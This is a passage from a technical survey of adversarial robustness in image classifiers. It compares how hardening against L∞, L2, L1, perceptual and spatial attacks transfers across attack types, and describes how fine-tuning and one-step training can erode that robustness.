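Training on the average of the three attacks scored 49.9% in the last column, so both methods gave a robust accuracy of about 50%. If there were no trade-off, a single network could in principle have reached 71.8%, the lowest of the three specialists' scores.

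Gradient masking caused part of the shortfall. The network hardened against L∞ kept 78.1% accuracy under L2-bounded PGD, but only 14.0% under the label-only Boundary Attack. Its first layer had learned a threshold at a pixel value of about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot push them over the threshold. An L2 attacker can, but the gradient through the threshold is zero until a pixel crosses it, so PGD has no information about which pixels to raise. Networks trained against all three norms also learned to threshold pixels, so the L1 and L2 attacks used in their training were too weak. The threshold also explains why Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had seemed robust to L2 attacks.

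CIFAR-10 showed a milder trade-off.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | L1, 2000/255 | Worst of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against L∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Against L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Against both | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Hardening against L∞ raised L1 accuracy from 0.0% to 16.4%, although the two-classifier example suggests that it should make L1 attacks easier. The simplest explanation is that training shrank the gradient as well as concentrating it. The trade-off doesn't appear in a comparison with the standard network, which had no robustness to lose in either norm. It appears only in comparison with the networks trained against a single attack, because the network trained against both fell about five points short of the 66.2% that would have been possible without a trade-off.

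Results conflict on whether L∞ hardening helps against rotation and translation. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under these attacks from 5.9% to about 9%. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy fell from 25.9% to between 15.5% and 18.5%, but they used a coarser search and a different form of adversarial training. In both studies, rotations and shifts chosen by an attacker still fooled the hardened network on most images.

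### Rival accounts of the vulnerability

Researchers disagree about why standard networks are easy to fool, and their explanations imply different ranges of attacks that should work.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this vulnerability to excess linearity, noting that designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train. If they are right, the dual-norm formula should hold approximately, and a standard network should fail in every Lp norm whose budget is large enough for the network's gradient. The close fit that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found supports this for small changes. The test in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* is evidence against the linearity explanation, and Ilyas and colleagues add that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The explanation also explains little about rotations, which change pixel values far too much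 for a linear approximation at the original image to be reliable.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the boundary between classes can extend beyond the region where real images lie and tilt so that it runs close to them. They attributed this tilt to overfitting, so better regularisation should make the model less vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues object that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help classify new images, and that overfitting would not produce such patterns.

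A geometric explanation puts the cause in the number of dimensions. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered any classifier and any class that it assigns to at most half of all possible images. They proved that a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least:

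1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class divided by the density of an even spread over all possible images. If the class is evenly spread, U is 1, and an L2 budget of 0.5 is enough to get at least 93% of its images misclassified. The same bound holds for L∞, but at a budget of 8/255 it is negative and guarantees nothing. From this geometry we would therefore expect wide vulnerability in L2 and much less in L∞, although standard networks fail easily in both.

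Even in L2, the guarantee at 0.5 disappears once U exceeds about 15, and photographs are far more concentrated than that. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make this objection, and Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the data distribution matters more than the dimension. The theorem also applies equally to hardened and standard classifiers, so it cannot explain the difference between them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as image dimension grew, for both standard and hardened networks. But real data violated key assumptions of the theory, so geometry alone may not explain the trend.

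Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation that does distinguish hardened from unhardened networks. They started from random noise, changed it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence, and measured how many dimensions the resulting images filled. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those with higher L∞ robust accuracy had classes with fewer dimensions, down to about 250, and reaching them required larger changes to the noise.

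If a class region extends in nearly every direction, an attacker should be able to reach it under almost any kind of limit on the perturbation, so this explanation predicts that the model is open to many kinds of attack. The evidence is weaker than the two correlations suggest, because noise already varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and images that move only a short way from noise will score a high dimension for that reason alone. One network with 43.2% robust accuracy still had classes of between about 1,400 and 3,000 dimensions, so substantial L∞ robustness does not require a low dimension.

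Limited training data is another possible explanation. Ilyas and colleagues describe a model by Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. If this explanation is right, more data should improve robustness to the attacks covered in training, but ordinary training would still leave a model vulnerable because it doesn't look for a robust solution. The best CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since they rely on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Tramèr and Boneh's results are also consistent with it. Their CIFAR-10 networks, trained against two attack types, reached 100% accuracy on the training images but far less on new ones. However, in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict between accuracy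 and robustness remains even with unlimited data.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trace one cause of vulnerability to how a network represents features. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the representations overlap and a change aimed at one feature disturbs others. In synthetic tests, this overlap was enough to make a network vulnerable. Overlap and non-robust features in the data could both contribute to a model's vulnerability. The overlap explanation also suggests that which attacks work depends on which features overlap.

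### How far the linear and Gaussian results carry

Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distributions are much simpler than real images and do not show that adversarial examples are inevitable. They suggest only that current networks learn superficial patterns with some of the same properties. They also proved that, for a linear classifier, mixing two Lp attacks in proportion gives the attacker no advantage over choosing the better one for each image, but mixing an L∞ attack with a rotation does give an advantage. This prediction held up in their tests on CIFAR-10. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered the accuracy of the network trained against both from 61.1% to 58.0%, while mixing L∞ changes with rotation and translation lowered the corresponding network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

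Other results depend on the classifier being linear. Rowe and colleagues proved that, in the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, no linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against an attacker who applies a rotation or shift and then a full L∞ perturbation. This is no better than guessing between two classes. Deep networks trained against such combinations reached 61.7% on MNIST and 35.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The deep networks differed from the linear classifiers in data as well as design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of non-linearity, but it shows that we cannot infer what a deep network can achieve from the linear limit.

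The Gaussian model has also been overextended to fine-tuning, in which developers continue training an existing network on a new task. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) calculated that updating all d weights lets a classifier reach 99% accuracy with weak features of strength 2.33/√(2d), and concluded that full fine-tuning makes a model more vulnerable. But the update in this calculation doubles every weight, which cannot change a linear classifier's predictions. The required strength stays at 2.33/√d, so any loss of robustness during fine-tuning has to be established by experiment.

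## Side-by-side tests of hardened and unhardened models

Researchers need experiments to learn whether hardening a network against one attack helps or hurts it against others, because theory alone does not settle the question. They train one architecture several times, once on ordinary images and once against each of several attacks, and then run every attack on every version.

### Five versions of one network

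Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compared hardened and unhardened versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They tested each version with AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 1, and with the displacement attack StAdv and the recolouring attack ReColorAdv at their original strengths. They also calculated union accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every one of the attacks. Union accuracy therefore cannot exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies. All figures in the table are percentages.

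| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Against L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| Against L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Against StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Against ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

The standard network keeps almost no accuracy under any of the four attacks. Hardening it against L∞ attacks lowers clean accuracy by eight points but raises accuracy under all four, including the three not used in training. The gain is largest under the recolouring attack, ReColorAdv, where the hardened network is more accurate than under the L∞ attack. This is probably because ReColorAdv must change all pixels of the same colour in the same way, while an L∞ attacker can change each pixel separately.

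The L∞-hardened network has a robust accuracy of 49.0% against L∞ attacks, but StAdv still defeats it on 95.2% of images. The network classifies only 1.0% of images correctly under all four attacks, so an attacker who can choose any of the four for each image succeeds on the other 99%.

Hardening against StAdv gave almost no protection against other attacks. The network's accuracy was 53.9% under StAdv but only 0.1% and 0.2% under the L∞ and L2 attacks and 5.1% under recolouring. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the strength of the displacements used in training, accuracy rose to 76.1% under StAdv but only to 0.2% under L∞ and 0.5% under L2. Training against one attack can also help against a second much more than training against the second helps against the first. L∞ training gives 54.5% accuracy under recolouring, but recolouring training gives only 8.5% under L∞.

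The architecture and images are the same for every version, so these differences come from the training method. The standard network scores almost zero in every column, so any protection a hardened version has against an attack left out of its training comes from the hardening. But Laidlaw and colleagues trained each version separately and did not alter it afterwards, so their results don't cover hardened networks that a developer later fine-tunes or compresses. Such a network might keep part of its protection.

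### The same test on larger photographs

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, and added the attack on JPEG coefficients. The L∞ budget was 4/255 and the L2 budget was about 4.7.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
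| Against L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| Against L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| Against JPEG | 84.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 74.8 | 0.3 | 21.0 | 0.1 |
| Against StAdv | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Against ReColorAdv | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 |

The standard network again fails under every attack. L2 hardening now protects much more broadly than L∞ hardening, with a union accuracy of 12.3% against 0.5%, but it lowers clean accuracy by another six points. The network hardened against recolouring is at most a few tenths of a point better than the standard one under any other attack, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher.

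### Measuring what people notice

The columns of these tables are comparable only if the budgets are about equally strict. To compare changes of different kinds, Laidlaw and colleagues used a perceptual distance called Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues had introduced in 2018. It compares how a neural network represents two images internally:

1. Run both images through the same network and record the outputs of several layers. At each position in the image, a layer produces a list of numbers, one for each feature it detects.
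2. Scale every such list so that its Euclidean length is 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by √(width × height) of that layer, so that large layers don't dominate, and join everything into one long list φ(x).
4. The distance between images x and x′ is ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Suppose a layer has one position and two features, and the original image gives the outputs (3, 4), which scale to (0.6, 0.8). If an altered image gives (6, 8), the scaled outputs are the same and the distance is 0. If it gives (4, 3), the scaled outputs are (0.8, 0.6) and the distance is about 0.28. LPIPS therefore measures changes in the relative strength of the features, not in their overall strength.

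The researchers checked the measure against human judgement by showing people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a photograph and an altered version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank in between, and asking whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering the five attacks in the ImageNet-100 table and two new ones, each at three strengths. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, a rough false-alarm rate.

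When LPIPS used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, an attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed the attack. LPIPS did better than plain L2 distance even when its network had random, untrained weights. But the correlation is between averages over many images, so LPIPS can still misjudge a particular image.

At the ImageNet-100 budgets, people in the study noticed 11% of the L∞ changes, 12% of the L2 changes, 16% of the JPEG changes and 17% of the displacements, but 42% of the recolourings. The ReColorAdv column therefore shows results for considerably more visible changes than the other columns. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the usual figure for CIFAR-10, people noticed 39% of the changes to these larger photographs.

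### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues then used LPIPS to define the allowed changes in training. Perceptual adversarial training solves the same min–max problem as ordinary adversarial training, but the set of allowed images is now every x′ whose LPIPS distance from x is at most ε. To find adversarial examples in that set, the attacker solves:

maximise margin(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε) over x′

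Here d is the LPIPS distance. The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows steadily outside it. In tests, the attack starts with λ at 0.01, multiplies it by ten each time the result lies outside the budget, and after five rounds projects any image still outside back into the budget. This is too slow for training, so the training version runs once, raising λ from 1 to 10, and skips the projection. LPIPS can use either a fixed AlexNet or the classifier being trained as its network.

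The table compares perceptual training with L2 hardening and with two ways of training on all the narrow attacks together. The perceptually trained networks were not trained on any of these attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 union | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L2 | 85.0 | 4.0 | 75.3 | 12.3 |
| One attack at random per step | 85.2 | 0.7 | 78.6 | 0.9 |
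| Worst attack for each image | 84.0 | 21.4 | too slow to run | too slow to run |
| Perceptual, classifier's own features | 82.4 | 21.9 | 72.6 | 32.5 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 71.6 | 27.8 | 75.7 | 25.5 |

On ImageNet-100, the network trained with its own features had 37.7% to 53.0% accuracy across the five attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by measuring the adversarial examples. The L∞ and L2 sizes of the changes varied greatly from one attack to another, so an Lp budget large enough to include them all would ruin training. Their LPIPS distances were similar, so a single moderate budget could cover them.

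The size of the changes made to the training images matters, as does how they are measured. When the researchers projected the CIFAR-10 training examples back inside the budget, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%, close to the 4.0% achieved by L2 hardening. With AlexNet features, reducing the budget from 1.0 to 0.7 lowered union accuracy from 27.8% to 16.7%. So part of the advantage came from training on larger changes than the stated budget suggests.

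Perceptual training also leaves a network vulnerable to attacks within the threat model it was trained for. The perceptual attack reduced the two CIFAR-10 networks to 2.1% and 9.8% accuracy, and the better ImageNet-100 network to 2.4%. It caused errors on nearly every image that the L2 attack or StAdv could break. The L2 attack and StAdv broke sets of images that overlapped only partly, which helps explain why a network can be fairly accurate against one attack and still have a very low union accuracy.

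### Five types of attack at many strengths

Comparing models at one budget per attack can mislead, because different budgets might reverse their order. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore varied both the type and the strength of attack in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. "Transfer" here means cross-attack robustness. They used L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic (smooth displacement) attacks, each at six or seven strengths, for a total of 32. Each strength was double the one before, so the L∞ attacks, for example, ran from one level to 32. They trained a separate ResNet-50 network on ImageNet-100 against each attack, then tested every network against all 32.

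They set two rules for choosing the range of attack strengths. The weakest version of an attack should be so mild that training against it barely lowers clean accuracy. The strongest should either cause large losses even in a network trained against it or change the image enough to confuse people. To show why this matters, they cut the ranges so that some attacks were stronger than others, and the L1 and elastic attacks then looked stronger than in the full results.

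Elastic training protected poorly against the other attack types, as StAdv training did in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. Training against elastic deformations of strength 4 or more generally raised accuracy under strong elastic attacks but lowered it under all the other types, a pattern that no test at a single strength could have revealed.

L2 training did slightly worse than L∞ training against L∞ attacks and better against all other attacks, at every strength where L∞ training helped. This agrees with the ImageNet-100 table above and makes it less likely that the advantage of L2 hardening there resulted only from the choice of budgets.

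Kang and colleagues' attacks were easier to resist than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, because each had to produce a specific wrong class, chosen at random, rather than any wrong class. Kang and colleagues also doubted that their elastic attack always found the most damaging deformation, even with 100 steps.

### Training against several norms together

If each kind of hardening leaves gaps, a developer can train against several attacks together. The trade-off theorem of Tramèr and Boneh says that this can't always succeed, but part of the shortfall in practice comes from the training algorithm. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, pointed out that earlier methods ran a separate search in each norm and compared only the final results. Their method, multi steepest descent, combines the searches:

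1. From the current perturbation, take the best small step for each of the L∞, L2 and L1 norms, which gives three candidates.
2. Project each candidate into the budget for its own norm.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and start the next step from it.

The final perturbation lies within one of the three budgets, so a single-norm attacker could also have used it, but the search can switch norms as it runs to reach it. Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 1,000 images with gradient and gradient-free attacks, most of them restarted ten times. The last column is the union accuracy.

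| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | L∞, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L∞ | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Against L2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| Against L1 | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Worst of three separate attacks | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Average of three separate attacks | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

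A network trained with multi steepest descent was only 2.7 points less accurate under L∞ attacks than one trained against L∞ attacks alone, and its union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all the attack types, was three times as high. Its union accuracy was 47.0%, just below its lowest accuracy under a single attack type, 48.0%. The comparison did not include an unhardened network, but in Tramèr and Boneh's tests a standard CIFAR-10 network scored 0.0% under both L∞ and L1 attacks.

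A network's robustness in a norm it wasn't trained on depends heavily on the perturbation budget. The L∞-hardened network here keeps 57.3% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, which is higher than its accuracy under L∞ attack. The L∞-hardened network of Laidlaw and colleagues kept 19.2% at an L2 budget of 1. The networks and attacks also differ, so the budget may not explain the whole gap.

The L1-hardened network is vulnerable even to L1 attacks. It resisted the gradient attack used in its training fairly well, but gradient-free L1 attacks reduced its accuracy to 7.9%.

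Simpler ways of combining attacks gave inconsistent results. Averaging over the attacks beat training on the worst one in this table, but training on the worst one did better on MNIST and in Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. On MNIST, worst-attack training exceeded 40% union accuracy in only about a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while multi steepest descent exceeded 50% in about 40% of them.

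### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

Training against a list of attacks still assumes that the defender knows which attacks to list. In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker a small budget for changing the main object and a much larger one for the background, for instance four and 20 levels. An extra term in the attacker's objective keeps the altered background from drawing attention. The attack was very effective against networks hardened to ordinary budgets. Networks trained against it resisted it better and did about as well as those networks under ordinary attacks.

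In a 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang and colleagues introduced a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. Developers may not train on any of its eight main attacks, which include JPEG and elastic changes, overlaid wood-grain rings, snowflakes, pixelation and a kaleidoscope of coloured shapes. Every attack uses projected gradient descent to optimise its own set of variables, such as the brightness of each snowflake. The score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks, which is less strict than union accuracy because a model can fail completely under one attack and still score well.

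| ImageNet model | Hardening | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | Mean over eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt, 89 million weights | none | 83.8 | not given | 9.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-large) | none | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

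The standard ResNet-50 scores at most 6.3% under any of the eight attacks. Hardening raises the score under every attack, but the L∞-hardened network's score ranges from 23.9% under the wood-grain attack to 0.7% under the kaleidoscope attack. L2 hardening again does better overall than L∞ hardening. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, also gains from hardening. The unhardened network of about the same size scores less than half as high as the hardened ConvNeXt-base.

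The last two rows show that a standard model can have some protection. ConvNeXt-V2-large has 0.0% accuracy under the L∞ attack, yet it scores almost twice as high on the unforeseen attacks as the L∞-hardened ResNet-50. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a very large image collection, has the highest score in the table. Its accuracy under the kaleidoscope attack is 46.2%, compared with 2.5% for the hardened ConvNeXt-base. These models differ from the ResNet-50 in size, design and training data, so the comparison does not show which difference produced the gain. It does show that better general training can protect against some large, visible changes while leaving a model open to small Lp perturbations.

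DINOv2's 15.3% under the L∞ attack may also be too high, because it comes from projected gradient descent alone. In *Robustness Tokens* (2025), AutoAttack reduced six unhardened DINOv2 models to between 0.3% and 1.9% accuracy on ImageNet, though the budget may not have been the same. After hardening against projected gradient descent, the six models' accuracy was between 24.2% and 60.1%, with the largest models doing best. The paper's description suggests that the researchers made the adversarial examples on the unhardened originals. If so, attacking the hardened models directly would probably lower their accuracy.

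Perceptual adversarial training also beat Lp hardening on a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, scoring 26.2% compared with 22.6% for the best Lp-hardened network. The gain was much smaller than the one Laidlaw and colleagues found in union accuracy on their five attacks. Changing the training images can help as much. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, the data-augmentation method PixMix scored 15.0% alone, L∞ training at 4/255 scored 37.3%, and the two together scored 45.1%. Networks hardened on 50 million synthetic images reached about 51%.

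### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods score higher against several attacks, but hardening still protects against some attacks better than others. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is one of the largest tests so far. It covers 240 combinations of pretrained network, training loss and fine-tuning method on six small datasets. The researchers hardened every network only against L∞ changes of 4/255, then tested it on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur and snow, and under L∞, L2 and L1 attacks.

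On two of the six datasets, the best networks kept more than 80% accuracy in all five conditions. Across all six, the best combination, a ConvNeXt-base network, averaged about 66%. Networks that ranked high in one condition usually ranked high in the others (average correlation 0.80). These results are more encouraging than the older ones, but the L2 budget was 2, less than half the 4.7 in Laidlaw and colleagues' ImageNet-100 tests. All 240 combinations include hardening, so the study ranks ways of hardening a network but doesn't measure what hardening adds.

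*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) concludes that adversarial training, including the perceptual kind, is effective only against the attacks used in training. The paper favours purification, which cleans up an image before classifying it and did better against unseen norms. However, adversarial training did better than purification when the search algorithm changed and the L∞ budget stayed the same. Attackers have broken many purification defences by adapting to them, so purification's advantage on unseen norms may partly reflect attacks that did not adapt enough.

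Hardening against random damage can be just as specific as hardening against attacks. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on blurred photographs and raised its accuracy on new blurred ones from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Its accuracy on noisy photographs barely changed, and training on noise did equally little for blur. Laidlaw and colleagues found that on ImageNet-100 photographs with simulated weather, their standard network lost less accuracy than any of the L∞, L2 or perceptually hardened networks, although the hardened networks lost less when averaged over all types of corruption.

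*S2O* (2026) reports the highest union accuracy so far across the three Lp norms for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at two sets of budgets. The method adds a term based on the second-order statistics of the network's weights to an earlier multi-norm training scheme. One set allows L2 changes of 1.5, three times the budget Maini and colleagues used, while its L∞ budget is about the same as theirs and its L1 budget is the same. In September 2026, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still judged gains against diverse threats to be limited. It found that new training losses improve only marginally on ordinary adversarial training, while larger models and ensembles need too much computation for practical use.

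## Experiments in which a hardened model loses its robustness

Developers often fine-tune a trained network for a new task or compress it to save memory, and either change can undo adversarial training. Hardening can also fail during training if the attack used is too weak or someone has tampered with the images.

### Retraining the last layers

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, started from Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network, which had a robust accuracy of 45.84% under 20-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Shafahi's team divided the network into 17 blocks, reinitialized the blocks nearest the output, and retrained only those blocks on ordinary images for 20,000 steps. The first run retrained the last block, and each later run added one more.

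Retraining only the final classification layer and the preceding normalisation block slightly raised robust accuracy, but robust accuracy dropped suddenly as the retraining extended further back towards the input. A hardened CIFAR-100 network behaved the same way. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that a hardened network's robustness comes mainly from its feature extractor, the layers that turn an image into the features the final layer classifies.

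Resetting a block deletes its hardened weights, so the drop in robustness shows only that ordinary training does not rebuild them. Ordinary training might not have damaged the weights if the researchers had left them in place.

If a hardened model's robustness comes from its feature extractor, a new classifier built on that extractor should be partly robust too. To test this, Shafahi and colleagues froze a hardened CIFAR-100 network and trained a new final layer on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The resulting model had 72.05% clean accuracy and 17.70% robust accuracy, compared with 83.05% and 0.00% when they started from a standard network. Starting from a hardened ImageNet network gave 88.33% clean accuracy and 22.66% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 5/255. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself gave 53.11% robust accuracy at the same budget, more than twice as much.

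In one test, adding five hidden layers on top of the frozen features of a standard, unhardened ImageNet network raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD attack from 0.00% to 6.61%. A margin-loss attack reduced it to 0.00% again, which suggests that the extra layers had only masked the gradient without making the network robust.

### Fine-tuning the whole network

Freezing the features limits how well a network can learn a new task. Shafahi and colleagues therefore let every layer train but penalised changes to the features:

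minimise the average of [ loss(x, y) + λ · ‖z(x) − z₀(x)‖₂ ]

Here z(x) is the list of features that the network currently computes for image x, and z₀(x) is the list that the original hardened network computed for it. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no new adversarial examples. The table shows the results of fine-tuning the hardened CIFAR-100 network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

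| Penalty λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |

With the penalty almost at zero, as in the first row, fine-tuning removed nearly all the robustness and produced the highest clean accuracy. The feature extractor was not reset this time, so ordinary fine-tuning can destroy hardened features by itself. With λ at 0.005, the network was as robust as the version with frozen features, and its clean accuracy was seven points higher.

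The loss of robustness seems to come more from the new task than from training on ordinary images. Shafahi and colleagues also fine-tuned the hardened CIFAR-10 network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with the penalty weight λ at only 0.00001, and robust accuracy fell only from 45.84% to 45.31%. On the new task, robust accuracy was only 4.70% even with a penalty 100 times as strong. A plausible reason is that the hardened network already classified most of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, so the training loss produced only small changes to its features. Longer training might have reduced robustness more.

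Li and colleagues measured robustness throughout fine-tuning, as often as every 50 steps. However, they started from a standard vision transformer and left hardened models to future work. They also limited L∞ perturbations to 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. On Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, robust accuracy rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning first adapts the general features from pretraining and later picks up non-robust features of the new data. The curves fit this explanation, but the researchers did not measure the features directly.

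Li and colleagues compared seven fine-tuning methods, and training only the final layer gave the worst balance of clean and robust accuracy on three of five datasets. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which the same method was the safe choice. Freezing a feature extractor preserves only the robustness it already has, and a standard network's features have little robustness.

### Catastrophic overfitting

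Adversarial training is slow because each step of the training attack requires another pass through the network. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, on Caltech256 in 2.26 hours with ordinary images and 13.50 hours with seven-step PGD examples. Training with FGSM, a one-step attack, took about a quarter as long as training with PGD. However, one-step training can end in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks.

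In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with three one-step methods. Each table entry gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at the budget used in training, averaged over three runs.

| L∞ budget | FGSM | FGSM with a random start | FGSM with an adaptive norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81%, 74.72% | 90.64%, 71.47% | 89.02%, 76.14% |
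| 4/255 | 87.86%, 61.58% | 86.58%, 54.85% | 85.71%, 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 84.89%, 0.00% | 80.14%, 35.77% | 79.81%, 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 80.23%, 0.00% | 61.65%, 0.00% | 71.12%, 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 74.61%, 0.00% | 69.20%, 0.00% | 58.43%, 25.89% |

FGSM training works well at a perturbation size of 4/255. At 8/255, the model finishes training with no robust accuracy but the highest clean accuracy in that row of the table.

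The collapse is possible because FGSM training uses only one altered version of each image, which is the worst one in the budget only if the loss is close to linear. A network can therefore reduce its training loss either by becoming robust throughout the budget or by developing a curved loss surface on which the FGSM step lands where the loss is low. Suppose that the loss is low when a colour value stays the same or rises by eight levels, but high when it rises by four. FGSM changes the value by eight levels in one step and misses the high loss at four, which PGD finds by moving two levels at a time.

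Mehouachi and Jabari link the onset of the collapse to a gradient concentrated on a few colour values. They measure concentration with a quantity adapted from quantum mechanics, the participation ratio:

PR₁ = ( ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ )²

Here g is the input gradient. If all 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image have equal size, PR₁ is 3,072. If 30 entries have equal size and the rest are almost zero, PR₁ is about 30. In the second case, FGSM still moves all 3,072 values by the full budget, although only 30 have much effect on the loss. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step is √(PR₁/d), where d is the number of colour values. It is 1 for the even gradient and about 0.10 (84 degrees) for the concentrated one. Most of the step for the concentrated gradient follows the signs of tiny entries, and a small change in the gradient can reverse those signs.

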